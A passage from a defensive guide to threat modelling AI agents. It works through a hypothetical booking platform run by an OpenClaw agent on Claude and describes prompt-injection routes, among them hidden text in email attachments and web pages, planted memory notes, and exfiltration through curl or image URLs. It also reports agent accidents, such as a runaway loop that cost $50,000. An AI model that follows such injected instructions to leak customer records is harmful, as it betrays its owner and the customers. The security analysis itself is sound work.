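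Accidents have no motive, so this test would wrongly remove them. Van hamme and colleagues say that any system with autonomous tool execution should always include an accidental source, and PocketOS shows why. Allahbakhsh and colleagues deliberately exclude accidental failures because penetration testing deals with failures that an adversary causes. A list of influence capabilities will therefore not cover accidents.

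West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources* reproduces another NIST category, structural sources, which covers equipment and software that fail without anyone making a mistake. Van hamme and colleagues leave it out of their table. A failed disk would hurt the booking platform, but the risk would be much the same without the agent, so the developer can handle it through ordinary backup planning.

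### Using attack catalogues as prompts

A team working only from memory will list the attacks it has heard of, and threat catalogues help it find others. MITRE ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they do it). Its "initial access" tactic is the natural place to look for entry points. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE's entries under that tactic mention web search results, messages, third-party skills and the underlying model. A developer who had thought only about email would find several more entry points by reading them.

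OWASP publishes one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another, dated December 2025, for agentic applications. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the agentic list. Shostack rates the OWASP list for language models as easy to learn and moderately demanding to use, and ATLAS as demanding to learn and use. He was comparing them with his own, shorter list, but the ratings suggest that a small team could sensibly read the OWASP lists in full and then look up the relevant parts of ATLAS.

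For each item, the team asks which channel it could happen through in this system and who could write to that channel. For "supply chain", the booking developer then identifies the email plugin and Claude. Shostack recommends the same approach for PHANTOM-B, whose eight threats he intends as prompts, not categories. A team should use each general threat to find specific instances, without worrying about which heading an instance belongs under.

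Copying a catalogue into the threat model is quicker, but it produces a poor list of entry points because catalogues mix different kinds of item. As Van hamme and colleagues summarise it, the OWASP list for language models includes a technique (prompt injection), an outcome (misinformation) and a design fault (excessive agency), none of which is an entry point. Catalogues also repeat themselves. MITRE's OpenClaw table uses the same sentence, about web search results, messages and third-party skills injecting instructions, for three different techniques. Someone who copied the table would list one weakness three times without separating the three channels, which different people can write to.

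Many catalogue items will also be irrelevant to a given system. In *ADMIn* (2024), Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss describe a method in which the team goes through a system's processes and inputs in order and attaches only the attacks that apply. They tried it with the developers of two products, one that identifies New Zealand species from photos and one that finds potholes in images of roads. Both models accepted only images, so the teams reasonably dropped prompt injection. The pothole team also dropped attacks that intercept data on its way to or from the model, because it trusted its cloud provider's security. That trust is an assumption, so the team should have kept the threat on record and noted the assumption beside it.

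A supplier's threat model cannot replace a business's own list of entry points either. OpenClaw does not accept vulnerability reports about installations exposed to the public internet, or about prompt injection that does not also bypass another boundary. These limits are understandable for a software project, but a business that runs the software still has to deal with both problems.

### Research attention and actual exposure

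Shahriar and colleagues distinguish eight entry points: the user's query, the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model), retrieved documents, observations of the environment such as a web page or screenshot, tool responses, messages between agents, persistent memory, and the agent's reflections on its own work. Their survey also includes figures on how often researchers attack each one. Of the 86 papers on threats in the survey, 74 describe an attack through an identifiable channel.

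Attacks evaluated in 42 of the 74 papers (56.8 percent) enter through conversational input, which combines the user's query and the system prompt. Tool responses are an entry point in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in five. No paper evaluates an attack through an agent's reflections. The counts overlap because one paper may cover several entry points.

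Conversational input gets the most research attention partly because of "methodological convenience", according to Shahriar and colleagues. Researchers can test it through a chat window, but they have to build a whole system before they can test an attack on memory or on a group of agents. Much of this work also concerns jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its safety rules. The booking agent's main user is its owner, who has little reason to do that. A public chatbot would be much more exposed, since any visitor can type into it.

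The developer can't conclude anything about the safety of reflections from the zero, because no paper in the survey tested them. The amount of evidence for an entry point also depends on which studies a review includes. Shahriar and colleagues found that only one of 25 papers with benchmarks tested persistent memory, but Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, place memory among the areas where evidence is concentrated. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released code, data or other materials, and they excluded general attacks on chatbots. They warn that the gaps they found describe their selection and not the whole field.

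A published attack is good evidence that a channel can be dangerous, but the number of papers about that channel does not show how many strangers can write to it in a particular deployment, or what the agent could then do. For the booking platform, a count of last month's support emails from unknown senders would be more informative.

### The booking platform's seven entry points and four threat sources

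Van hamme and colleagues describe a deployment with seven entry points. The skill ratings below are initial judgements, which the developer should revise as attacks and settings change.

| Entry point | Who could write to it | Skill needed | Does it reach Claude as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Anyone the agent's settings admit, or someone who takes over the developer's account | Low if strangers can write; otherwise moderate | Yes |
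| Support email | Anyone who has the address | Low | Yes, including attachments that the agent opens |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page the agent visits | Low to moderate | Yes; code on the page also runs in the browser |
| Workspace files | Writers of outside code or documents that the developer saves there | Moderate | Yes, when the agent opens them |
| Memory | Anyone whose email or web page the agent has stored a note about | Moderate | Yes, in later jobs |
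| Extension code | The extension's maintainer, or someone who takes over the maintainer's account | Moderate to high | Partly; the code runs directly, but any instructions reach Claude |
| Model provider | Anthropic's staff, an intruder in its systems, or people whose text entered the training data | High | No; it shapes how Claude responds to all other text |

Van hamme and colleagues treat Telegram as open to outsiders. OpenClaw's gateway can restrict Telegram to approved senders, so the developer should check that setting before rating the channel. Even with that restriction, an outsider's text can reach the agent if the developer forwards a customer's message to it.

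Customers can also reach Claude by typing instructions into the notes on a booking, which Claude will read when it queries the database. The developer can record this entry point under support email, because the same people write the text and an attack takes the same skill.

Web pages deserve close attention as entry points. MITRE reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a page with hidden instructions that made OpenClaw run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. In another attack, one click on a link let a malicious page reach the gateway and change the agent's configuration without relying on the model to follow instructions. That flaw affected certain versions of OpenClaw, so the developer should record which version is installed.

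The list assumes that nobody can reach OpenClaw's control interface from the internet. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of these interfaces exposed and could read the credentials for connected services through them. The developer should write down the assumption and test it. If the assumption is wrong, the interface is an eighth entry point and probably the most urgent.

Van hamme and colleagues select four threat sources for the deployment.

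| Threat source | Capability | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Low | Puts instructions in a support email |
| Competitor | Moderate | Uses email or poisoned web pages to get the customer database or source code |
| Opportunistic outsider | Low to moderate | Leaves instructions on web pages for any agent that visits |
| Accidental | Not rated | The agent makes a harmful mistake during ordinary work |

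They consider the malicious customer the most realistic adversary because customers normally write to support, and doing so requires little skill. The accidental source has no capability rating because a mistake involves no attacker.

None of the four descriptions mentions extension code or the model provider. The developer could add a description of a supplier, one of NIST's existing categories, to cover a dishonest or hacked maintainer of the email plugin. An attacker would have a credible motive, because the plugin handles customers' messages and runs on a machine that holds the database password. For the model provider, Anthropic, the developer might instead rely on a written assumption of the kind Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend. The later coverage check can use either a description or a written assumption.

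## Listing the harms to the business

The booking developer now has a list of people who could get text or code to the agent, but the list doesn't show what the business would lose if one of them succeeded. MATRA's impact assessment adds this information by having the owner rate each possible loss.

Many companies already do something similar when they plan for disasters. A traditional business impact analysis works out how long the company could manage without each system, so it covers only availability. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to confidentiality and integrity. An owner of an AI agent needs all three, because an agent can leak or corrupt records while every service is running normally. Quinn and colleagues also count people, buildings, services and intellectual property as assets, so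 a list of only databases and passwords is too short.

### Rating each asset

Each MATRA question about business impact covers one asset, one property (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and one threat source. For example, the developer might ask how much it would harm the business if a competitor got a copy of the production database. When the answer doesn't depend on who the attacker is, one question can cover every adversary. Van hamme and colleagues did this for the booking platform, but rated accidents separately.

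The answer gets one of three grades.

| Grade | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited disruption, financial loss or harm to reputation | Quick and straightforward |
| Moderate | Noticeable disruption or losses | Takes effort and extra resources |
| High | Major disruption, or significant financial loss or harm to reputation | Prolonged, and possibly impossible |

"Noticeable" and "significant" mean different things to different people, so the team should agree on figures before it rates anything. The booking developer might call a loss significant if it exceeds a month's revenue. Written examples also help. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), a comparison of four protocols for connecting agents, has a three-grade scale on which large-scale data theft is high and a fault that a rollback fixes immediately is low.

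The rating should ignore how likely the harm is. An owner who replies "that would never happen" is judging likelihood, which is part of the scoring step.

### Turning a rating into a scenario

Each impact scenario names an asset, the property that fails and the concrete harm. "Model compromised" isn't a scenario because it leaves out the harm. It could mean that Claude sends one customer's address to another customer, or that it cancels a week of bookings. The owner would rate these differently, and a defence against one might not prevent the other. If the owner still has to ask what happened next, the scenario needs more work.

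The harm must also be possible in the system under review. *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a client whose leaders worried about model theft and poisoned training data and told their security team to prepare defences against both. The application used another company's model through an API, so the client had no model to steal and no training data to poison. In another case, Mandiant found that developers were storing chatbot conversations in the browser history, where someone with access to the user's device could steal them. "Customers' chat histories copied from their browsers" would be a good scenario, and an owner could rate it without knowing anything about AI.

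### Harm without an attacker

Mandiant (2026) published a second report in September. One of its case studies, which Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises, describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop without any attacker being involved. In less than an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 API calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted business transactions.

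*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a more detailed, second-hand account. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in the ledger of a global financial-services company, and it could read and change the billing databases. It found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to reformat the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help.

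Van hamme and colleagues describe a hypothetical accident on the booking platform. The developer makes a routine request for the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including those that customers have paid for. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

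Such accidents seem to be common, although the figures come from companies with something to sell. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and verified 344 in which agents had damaged an organisation between September 2023 and May 2026. No external attacker was involved in 188 of these (55 percent), though that share may not hold for unreported incidents. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of people who manage cloud spending at large companies in the US, UK and India. Of the organisations surveyed, 97 percent had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. Even a small overrun counts towards that figure, but 36 percent had seen one materially affect their budget or operations.

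The team should therefore ask about accidents for every asset, even when it can't think how one could happen. At this stage, the owner only has to describe the damage.

### Harms that the three properties miss

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the condition of data and systems. An agent can cause a serious loss while all three are intact.

Suppose the support agent tells a customer that a booking is refundable when it isn't. Nobody has leaked or altered a record, and the service is running. Calling this a failure of integrity would stretch the term's usual meaning. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, defines integrity as keeping data and control flows trustworthy and free from changes by unauthorised parties, and no such party was involved here. Microsoft avoids this problem by telling teams to list the correctness of responses and users'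 trust as assets. The owner can then say how much a persuasive wrong answer would harm the business.

Runaway spending is also hard to classify. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists cloud resources among the assets but treats excessive consumption as a threat to availability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise puts time limits and caps on repeated calls under availability. That category suits attacks that flood a system until it stops, but it suits runaway spending less well because the bill grows only while the system stays up. At the financial-services company, a question about availability might have brought up the disrupted transactions, but probably not the $50,000.

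Any of these failures can lead to legal liability. For *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, Glinska (2026) interviewed Colin Graham, an analyst at SnowCrash Labs, and Gavin Aydelotte, a co-founder of the start-up, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Graham argues that companies remain responsible for what their agents produce and that blaming the agent won't hold up in court. Aydelotte says most risk programmes have no category for a model that does something nobody asked for. Their company profits from such worries, but an owner can easily add "who would have a claim against us?" to the list.

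There is a reasonable case for keeping confidentiality, integrity and availability as the starting point. *AI Security Map* (2025) traces failures in AI systems to their effects on people, such as financial loss or psychological harm. It concludes that attacks often compromise these properties first and cause other harms as a result. An owner who traces the consequences of each failure will therefore find many of the other harms. This argument is weaker for accidents, since a wrong answer or a large bill may not begin with a loss of any of the three.

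Several researchers have proposed extra properties. Baek and colleagues add six, including goal integrity (the agent still pursues the objective its owner authorised), oversight and accountability, and physical safety. *SoK* adds auditability, because an attacker might tamper with the logs of what an agent did. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds contextual security, which includes limiting an agent to information relevant to its current task, though it notes that the right context is hard to define when an agent accepts open-ended requests.

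These properties would catch more harms, but they make the work much longer. With seven assets, the original three properties produce 21 questions, and adding Baek and colleagues' six raises the total to 63. Many of the questions would also puzzle a business owner, who may not know what a failure of goal integrity would cost.

For a small business, a few invariants like those in TRACE are more practical. The booking developer could write that the agent never spends more than $50 a day, that it quotes refund terms only from the published policy, and that the developer can always find out why it sent a message. The developer then rates how harmful it would be if each statement stopped being true. Invariants cover only what somebody thought to write down, so they should supplement the questions about assets.

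### Who supplies the ratings

In Quinn and colleagues' approach, senior leaders decide how much risk the organisation will accept, and the owners of individual systems use that guidance to assign impact values.

Some agents have no owner. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* gives the example of a finance agent that kept its access to vendors' bank details after the employee who set it up left the company. Its token was valid and nothing looked suspicious, but nobody could say what the agent was for. A team that finds such an agent should get someone to take responsibility for it before rating anything, because otherwise the analyst will have to guess.

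Technical staff often guess badly at business losses because they don't see the relevant information. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint saying that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. An engineer may know that an agent could make 15,000 calls in an hour but not whether the company could absorb the cost. The finance department has the opposite problem, so engineers and finance staff should rate the harm from high usage bills together.

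Developers also have their own view of which risks matter. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers came from different product teams, and all had worked on the risks of an agentic product. Each first completed a questionnaire in which they rated how relevant various agent risks were to the product. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five of the relevant risks, chosen at random, and explained the order. They also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls for each.

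Inaccuracy came up most often. Nineteen of the 35 raised it, because an agent's errors can build up over a long task. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of intellectual property or personal information.

The developers ranked risks largely by how much they would hurt the product. To explain their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use the product, 12 failures after launch, 11 legal compliance and nine the priorities of clients or the business. They paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and threats to end users' privacy. One ranked the risk of exploiting users' trust low because it was further along the product's road map. Another described regulatory concerns as "not really my concern". Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks in other teams' components or outside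 their own role.

Some of their reasons would distort an impact rating. Fourteen developers considered how robust they thought their system was, and tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted the components involved. This makes sense when deciding what to work on next, but a data leak does the same damage however confident the developers were.

The developers in the study all worked for one company and described their own practice, and Lee and colleagues think the group may have been unusually aware of risk. The researchers did not ask anyone to fill in an impact matrix. Despite these limits, the results are a good reason not to let developers fill one in alone. Someone from customer support or the legal department would probably raise harms that the developers had left to others.

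Losses to outsiders are easy to omit even when the right people are present, because the question is about business impact. If a phishing message from the agent costs a customer their savings, MATRA's scale counts the loss only if it also harms the business, perhaps through bad publicity or a lawsuit. NIST defines risk more broadly, to include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. eLandings' *Categories of Harm and Impact Definitions*, from a fisheries reporting system, defines low, moderate and high separately for each kind of harm, and counts a financial loss "to any party". The booking developer could add that phrase to MATRA's scale.

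### The booking platform's seven assets and nine scenarios

Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets from the data flow diagram. Six are technical, and the seventh is the platform's end users. The end users are included because the agent can send messages in the developer's name, and an attacker could use that trusted channel to trick customers into giving up their passwords.

In the matrix below, the first grade in each cell is for an attack and the second, if there is one, is for an accident. Availability has a single grade for both. A dash means Van hamme and colleagues gave no rating, usually because they judged that the combination did not apply.

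| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credentials | High; accident Low | – | – |
| Messaging accounts | – | High; accident Moderate | – |
| Workspace files | High | High; accident Moderate | – |
| Conversation history and memory | – | Moderate; accident Moderate | – |
| The agent application | – | High; accident Moderate | Moderate |
| Production database | High | High; accident Moderate | High |
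| End users | High | High | – |

The deployment is modelled, so no real business owner confirmed these grades, and a developer with a similar system should question them. For example, the dash for the confidentiality of memory is doubtful because the agent's notes on support emails could contain customers' personal details.

Van hamme and colleagues derive nine impact scenarios from the matrix. Two of the rated cells have no scenario, which the later coverage check should detect.

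| No. | Asset | Property | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API credentials | Confidentiality | Someone copies the API keys out of the system | High |
| 2 | Messaging accounts | Integrity | Customers or contacts receive messages that the developer did not authorise | High |
| 3 | Workspace files | Confidentiality | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| 4 | Memory | Integrity | An attacker plants content in the agent's long-term memory | Moderate |
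| 5 | Production database | Availability | Heavy queries disrupt the booking platform and payments | High |
| 6 | Production database | Confidentiality | Someone copies customers' personal data and booking records | High |
| 7 | The agent application | Integrity | A configuration change weakens the security controls | High |
| 8 | Production database | Integrity | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
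| 9 | End users | Confidentiality and integrity | Customers receive phishing messages from the agent | High |

Scenario 5 is worded too narrowly because it includes a cause. A developer who took it literally would look for slow database queries and might never consider an agent deleting the database, as happened at PocketOS. "Customers cannot make or see bookings" would cover both. None of the nine scenarios covers a runaway bill, so the developer could add a scenario for the Anthropic account.

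Scenario 8 is graded High, but Van hamme and colleagues illustrate it with an accident, the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings. The matrix rates accidental corruption of the database as only Moderate. The scenario is High because MATRA gives each scenario the highest grade that any threat source received. The higher grade may well be right, since wrongly cancelled bookings and mistaken refunds could do lasting damage to a one-person business. But the developer should either correct the matrix or split the scenario in two, so that the accident and the attack each get a considered grade.

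### Ranking scenarios that are nearly all High

Eight of the nine scenarios have the same impact grade, so the impact ratings show only that planted memories matter less than the other eight. Some clustering is normal because the team builds its scenarios from the most serious cells. MATRA later separates the scenarios by combining impact with likelihood, but likelihood doesn't measure severity. Two equally likely scenarios with the same impact grade will still receive the same score, even if one would close the business and the other would only disrupt a weekend.

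The crowding occurs partly because MATRA's top grade covers both prolonged recovery and no recovery. *Level 2 Likeklihood and Impact Samples* (2020), a set of example scales from the security consultancy HALOCK, separates the two. In its example, a company with a health-tracking app defines one level of harm as high but recoverable and another as catastrophic for everyone involved.

The booking developer could split the High grade in the same way. Copied customer records (scenario 6) would go in the upper half because the copying can't be undone. An outage caused by heavy queries (scenario 5) would go in the lower half if the developer could stop the queries and restart the service. The grade for corrupted bookings (scenario 8) would depend on the backups. The developer could restore most of the records from a recent backup stored where the agent can't reach it, but without one the loss might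 be permanent.

Scenarios 1, 4 and 7 are harder to rate because each stops before the business has lost very much. A stolen API key, a planted memory and a weakened setting are dangerous mainly because of what an attacker does next, so their grades depend on how far ahead the rater looks. This may be why the stolen key is High and the planted memory only Moderate. The developer should extend each scenario to the eventual loss, such as a large bill on the stolen key, and rate that instead. If that loss is already on the list, the theft or the planted memory belongs as a step in that scenario's attack tree.

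## Connecting entry points to harms

The booking developer now has lists of seven entry points and nine harms. To find out which entry points lead to which harms, the developer has to work out the attack paths. An attack path is the full chain of steps from an entry point to an impact scenario. For example, a support email could make Claude query the database and send the results to a stranger.

The team traces each serious harm back to the entry points that could cause it, then traces each entry point forward to see what else it could lead to. Working backwards keeps the team's attention on losses that matter to the owner, while working forwards can reveal harms that nobody listed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts of complex systems in other industries often combine backward and forward techniques.

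### Attack trees, attack graphs and bow-ties

An attack tree works backwards from a harm to the steps that could cause it. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study how systems fail, and attack trees followed in the 1990s as the security equivalent. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that every step under an AND must happen for the event above it to occur, but only one step under an OR is needed. The analyst breaks steps down until they need no more detail, then identifies the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of steps that would cause the event at the top. If a burglar needs both a stolen key and a disabled alarm, those two steps form a minimal cut set, and preventing either one stops that burglary.

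Attack trees are good for finding steps that a defender could block. But somebody must name a harm before building a tree, so an exposed entry point can be missing from every tree.

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a guide based on his own security reviews, considers the root the hardest part of the tree. If the root is a vague harm, such as "attacker compromises the agent", the branches will be just as vague. He instead writes the root as a sentence that names a person, a goal and an impact. The booking developer might write, "As a malicious customer, I want the agent to send me other customers' records, so that I can sell them." If nobody can think of a person to put in the sentence, the threat probably isn't real.

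Attack graphs start from what an attacker can already reach. The analyst gives a program facts about the system and rules for what follows from them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a rule for a common break-in. If a program on a computer accepts network connections and has a remotely exploitable flaw, an attacker who can connect to it can run code on that computer. This conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy a condition of another rule. In the finished graph, each rule acts as an AND because all its conditions must hold, and each conclusion acts as an OR because any rule that leads to it is enough.

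Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source attack graph tool introduced in 2005, to cover machine-learning systems. MulVAL had treated a model's training data like any other file. The researchers added facts about which data trains which model, so the tool could infer that someone able to change the file could also influence the model's decisions. Attack graphs are good at finding combinations of weaknesses that each look minor alone.

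*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to groups of AI agents. One of its two test systems plans trips. An agent picks out the destination and dates from a request, another researches the city online, and a third writes the itinerary. In the attack, someone adds an instruction to favour a particular blog, where hidden text recommends a location the attacker chose. The itinerary then sends the traveller there. The extended MulVAL connected the three agents' weaknesses into one path. It started with those an outsider could reach and added steps until no rule took the path further.

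This result shows that an attack graph can represent an attack on several agents, but it doesn't show that the program could discover an unfamiliar one. Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for this particular attack, and other attacks need their own rules. The program also depends on a database of model weaknesses, which had only 44 records when they published. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that MulVAL needs regular updates as new attack techniques appear, and *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) reports that most attack graphs scale poorly to large networks. The graph's conclusions are also only technical. It might show that an agent could pass on false information, but a person would still have to work out how that would harm the business.

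A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes how to draw one. The team chooses the event, lists its causes, and places preventive controls between the causes and the event. It then lists the consequences and places damage-limiting controls between the event and the consequences. For the booking platform, the central event could be "Claude follows a stranger's instructions". Support emails and web pages would be on the left, and stolen records and phishing messages on the right.

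Many attacks on an agent pass through that one event, so a one-page bow-tie diagram can explain them to a business owner. Koessler and Schuett warn that the diagram assumes a simple chain of cause and effect and ignores interactions between causes, consequences or controls. They also say that drawing one often records what people already know instead of producing new knowledge. A bow-tie also leaves out paths that avoid the central event. For example, the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings involves no instructions from a stranger, so it would need a second diagram.

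Kolb and colleagues describe a bow-tie diagram with attack trees attached to the causes on the left, so that one diagram can cover both accidents and attacks. For a small team, it is simpler to draw attack trees for the serious harms, trace the entry points forward by hand, and use the bow-tie only to explain the results.

### How MATRA builds a tree

A MATRA tree has the impact scenario at the root and attack vectors at the ends of the branches. Between them are a level of attack objectives, which the attacker must all achieve for the harm to occur, and a level of attack techniques, which are alternative ways to achieve an objective.

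The team first divides the impact scenario into objectives. It then chooses techniques from threat catalogues and notes any existing controls. Finally, it uses the paths and trust boundaries in the data flow diagram to find the vectors for each technique.

Van hamme and colleagues give the attacker two objectives in every scenario on the booking platform. The first is always to redirect the agent, and the second depends on which property the asset would lose.

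| Property lost | What the attacker must do after redirecting the agent |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Send data outside the trust boundary |
| Integrity | Make the agent carry out an unauthorised action |
| Availability | Make the agent use excessive resources |

Accidents have the same structure, except that unexpected behaviour by the model replaces the attacker's redirection. Paid bookings disappear by mistake only if Claude writes the wrong database command and the command changes the data. If the command contains a syntax error, the database rejects it and no harm occurs.

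Every attack scenario includes redirecting the agent, so the developer can draw that branch once and attach it to each tree. Despite the name, a branch of an attack tree can have several parents, as Kolb and colleagues point out. The developer would still need to remove any vectors that a particular attacker couldn't use.

Each tree should include only vectors that could work in this system and cause the tree's harm. Ways of sending data out don't belong in the tree for corrupted bookings, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything. Resource-intensive queries belong only in the tree for database outages. Van hamme and colleagues give the example of a web page with instructions for the agent to pair every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the query would produce 100 million rows, and running it could take the platform down for all its customers.

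### The tree for stolen customer records

In scenario 6, a malicious customer steals other customers' personal data and booking records. The customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions for the agent that processes the email. The instructions are to query the customer records and send the results out. They could be hidden in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display, or in Unicode characters with no visible width.

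The table below shows the main branches. The rows for redirecting the agent include channels that other attackers might use, although a customer would most naturally use support email.

| Objective | Technique | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | Direct prompt injection | A message to the agent by email |
| | | A message to the agent on Telegram |
| | Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in an email attachment |
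| | | Hidden text on a web page |
| | | Hidden text in a workspace file |
| Get the data out | Use a tool | The shell tool sends the records with `curl`, a program for transferring data |
| | | The message tool emails the records |
| | Put the data in a web address | An image in the agent's Telegram reply |
| | | A link in the agent's Telegram reply |

The image is the least obvious of these vectors. The agent writes the developer a Telegram message that includes an image stored on the attacker's server, and encodes the stolen records in the image's web address. Telegram automatically fetches the image, which sends the records to the attacker without the developer clicking anything. A link works similarly but requires a click.

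The attacker needs one vector for each objective, so the table's five ways to redirect the agent and four ways to get the data out form 20 minimal cut sets. A flat list of threats would either include all 20 or, more likely, have a single "prompt injection" entry that omits how the data leaves.

Van hamme and colleagues point out that the whole attack can happen within one agent turn, meaning one round of processing a message and acting on it. The developer would have no natural opportunity to notice the query and stop the email.

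### Where the controls belong

Both objectives must succeed, so the developer could stop the theft by blocking either one, but redirection is hard to block. The agent has to read emails from customers, and the developer can't close that channel without giving up the support service. Filters can catch some injected instructions but not all, so Van hamme and colleagues focus mostly on limiting what a redirected agent can do.

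The tree also shows why one limit isn't enough. If the developer turns on OpenClaw's sandbox without network access, the shell tool can no longer send data with `curl`, which removes five of the 20 combinations. The other 15 remain because the message tool and the Telegram app that fetches the image both run outside the sandbox.

Van hamme and colleagues propose two further controls. An allow-list would restrict the addresses the agent can email, and a filter would remove or rewrite suspicious URLs in its replies. The filter deals with both Telegram vectors. The allow-list is less convincing against this attacker, because the agent has to answer customers and the malicious customer may already be on the list. The attacker could then receive the stolen records in an ordinary support reply. The developer would also need to approve replies by hand or have software block any reply that contains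 another customer's details.

Neither of the proposed controls covers the browser tool, which also runs outside the sandbox. An agent that can open any web address can put data in that address. The developer should restrict the browser to the sites the agent needs.

After receiving the instructions, the agent has to read the records before it can send the data, a step the two objectives skip. If the developer adds this step, they can see another control. They could give the agent a database account that shows only the records of the customer who wrote the email. Software outside Claude would have to select that customer, because injected instructions could make Claude ask for someone else's records. The developer would also have to move the existing database password out of the workspace folder, or the agent could use that instead.

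Other harms to the same database need different controls. A read-only account would prevent the agent from corrupting bookings, but it would not prevent theft, which requires only reading. It would also block legitimate changes, such as cancelling unpaid bookings. For those, Van hamme and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent. Limiting how long a query can run would help with outages. The sandbox prevents none of these three harms, because the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

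### Tracing entry points forward

Schneider begins with forward tracing. For each entry point, he writes a realistic attack and follows it through five zones: inputs, the agent's planning, its tools, its memory, and its messages to other agents. At each step he asks what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that protection failed. He then draws attack trees for the most serious paths. The method comes from his consulting practice, and a small team can follow it without special software. He explains how it differs from STRIDE and other frameworks but reports no test comparing their results.

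In the booking platform, a support email enters through the email plugin and reaches Claude, which can then use the shell, browser, file and message tools. The developer would quickly connect this entry point to stolen records, corrupted bookings and phishing messages. The platform has only one agent, so the last zone doesn't apply.

The memory zone leads to a path that a team working backwards might miss if it stopped looking after connecting support email to stolen records. The agent could save part of the customer's email as a note and do nothing harmful that day. Weeks later, when the developer asks for a list of recent sign-ups, the agent could retrieve the note, which instructs Claude to add an image whose address contains customer records. A control that applies only while the agent is handling email would not stop this attack.

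Forward tracing can also show that a tree has the wrong structure. The email plugin's code runs directly on the workstation, so if its maintainer turned hostile, the code might be able to read the database password from the workspace folder and copy the records. This theft would not involve Claude, so the objective of redirecting the agent would be unnecessary. The developer should add an OR directly below the root, with the two-objective attack on one side and the malicious plugin on the other. Limits on the agent's message tool would not stop the plugin, because its code could open its own connection to the internet.

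Schneider ends by checking whether a single session gives the agent all three parts of what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world. The booking agent has all three. Schneider recommends removing one of them from that type of session, whatever the tree shows about the individual steps.

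### Building trees automatically

Drawing trees for nine scenarios takes time, and a language model can do much of the drafting. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, present a system that builds attack trees from an application's source code. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services, and their system, ThreatForest, divides the job among several AI agents:

1. One agent reads the code and describes the application's technology, services and data flows. The user corrects the description, and another agent asks about anything that is unclear.
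2. An agent writes a list of threats. Each names an attacker, the attacker's access, an action and the resulting harm. The user can remove false alarms, change priorities and point out missing threats.
3. The system builds a separate tree for each threat, with AND and OR branches.
4. A smaller language model matches each step to the most similar description in MITRE ATT&CK, and an agent suggests countermeasures.
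5. Ordinary software estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each step and compiles a report.

Between stages, ordinary software also checks for missing information and references to components that don't exist, and sends the work back if it finds a structural fault. These checks can't detect when a well-formed tree describes an impossible attack.

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications. It produced 12 threats and an average of about 240 attack steps for each. Three AI raters scored the results on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, and a fourth AI checked their scores and could only confirm or lower them. The average scores were 0.63 for threats, 0.64 for attack trees and 0.68 for countermeasures. Matching steps to ATT&CK went much worse, with only 29 percent of the matches judged defensible. In one case, the system matched an insider's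 existing database permissions to a technique for running code on cloud services.

The researchers also gave the whole job to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a single conversation.

| | ThreatForest | Single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
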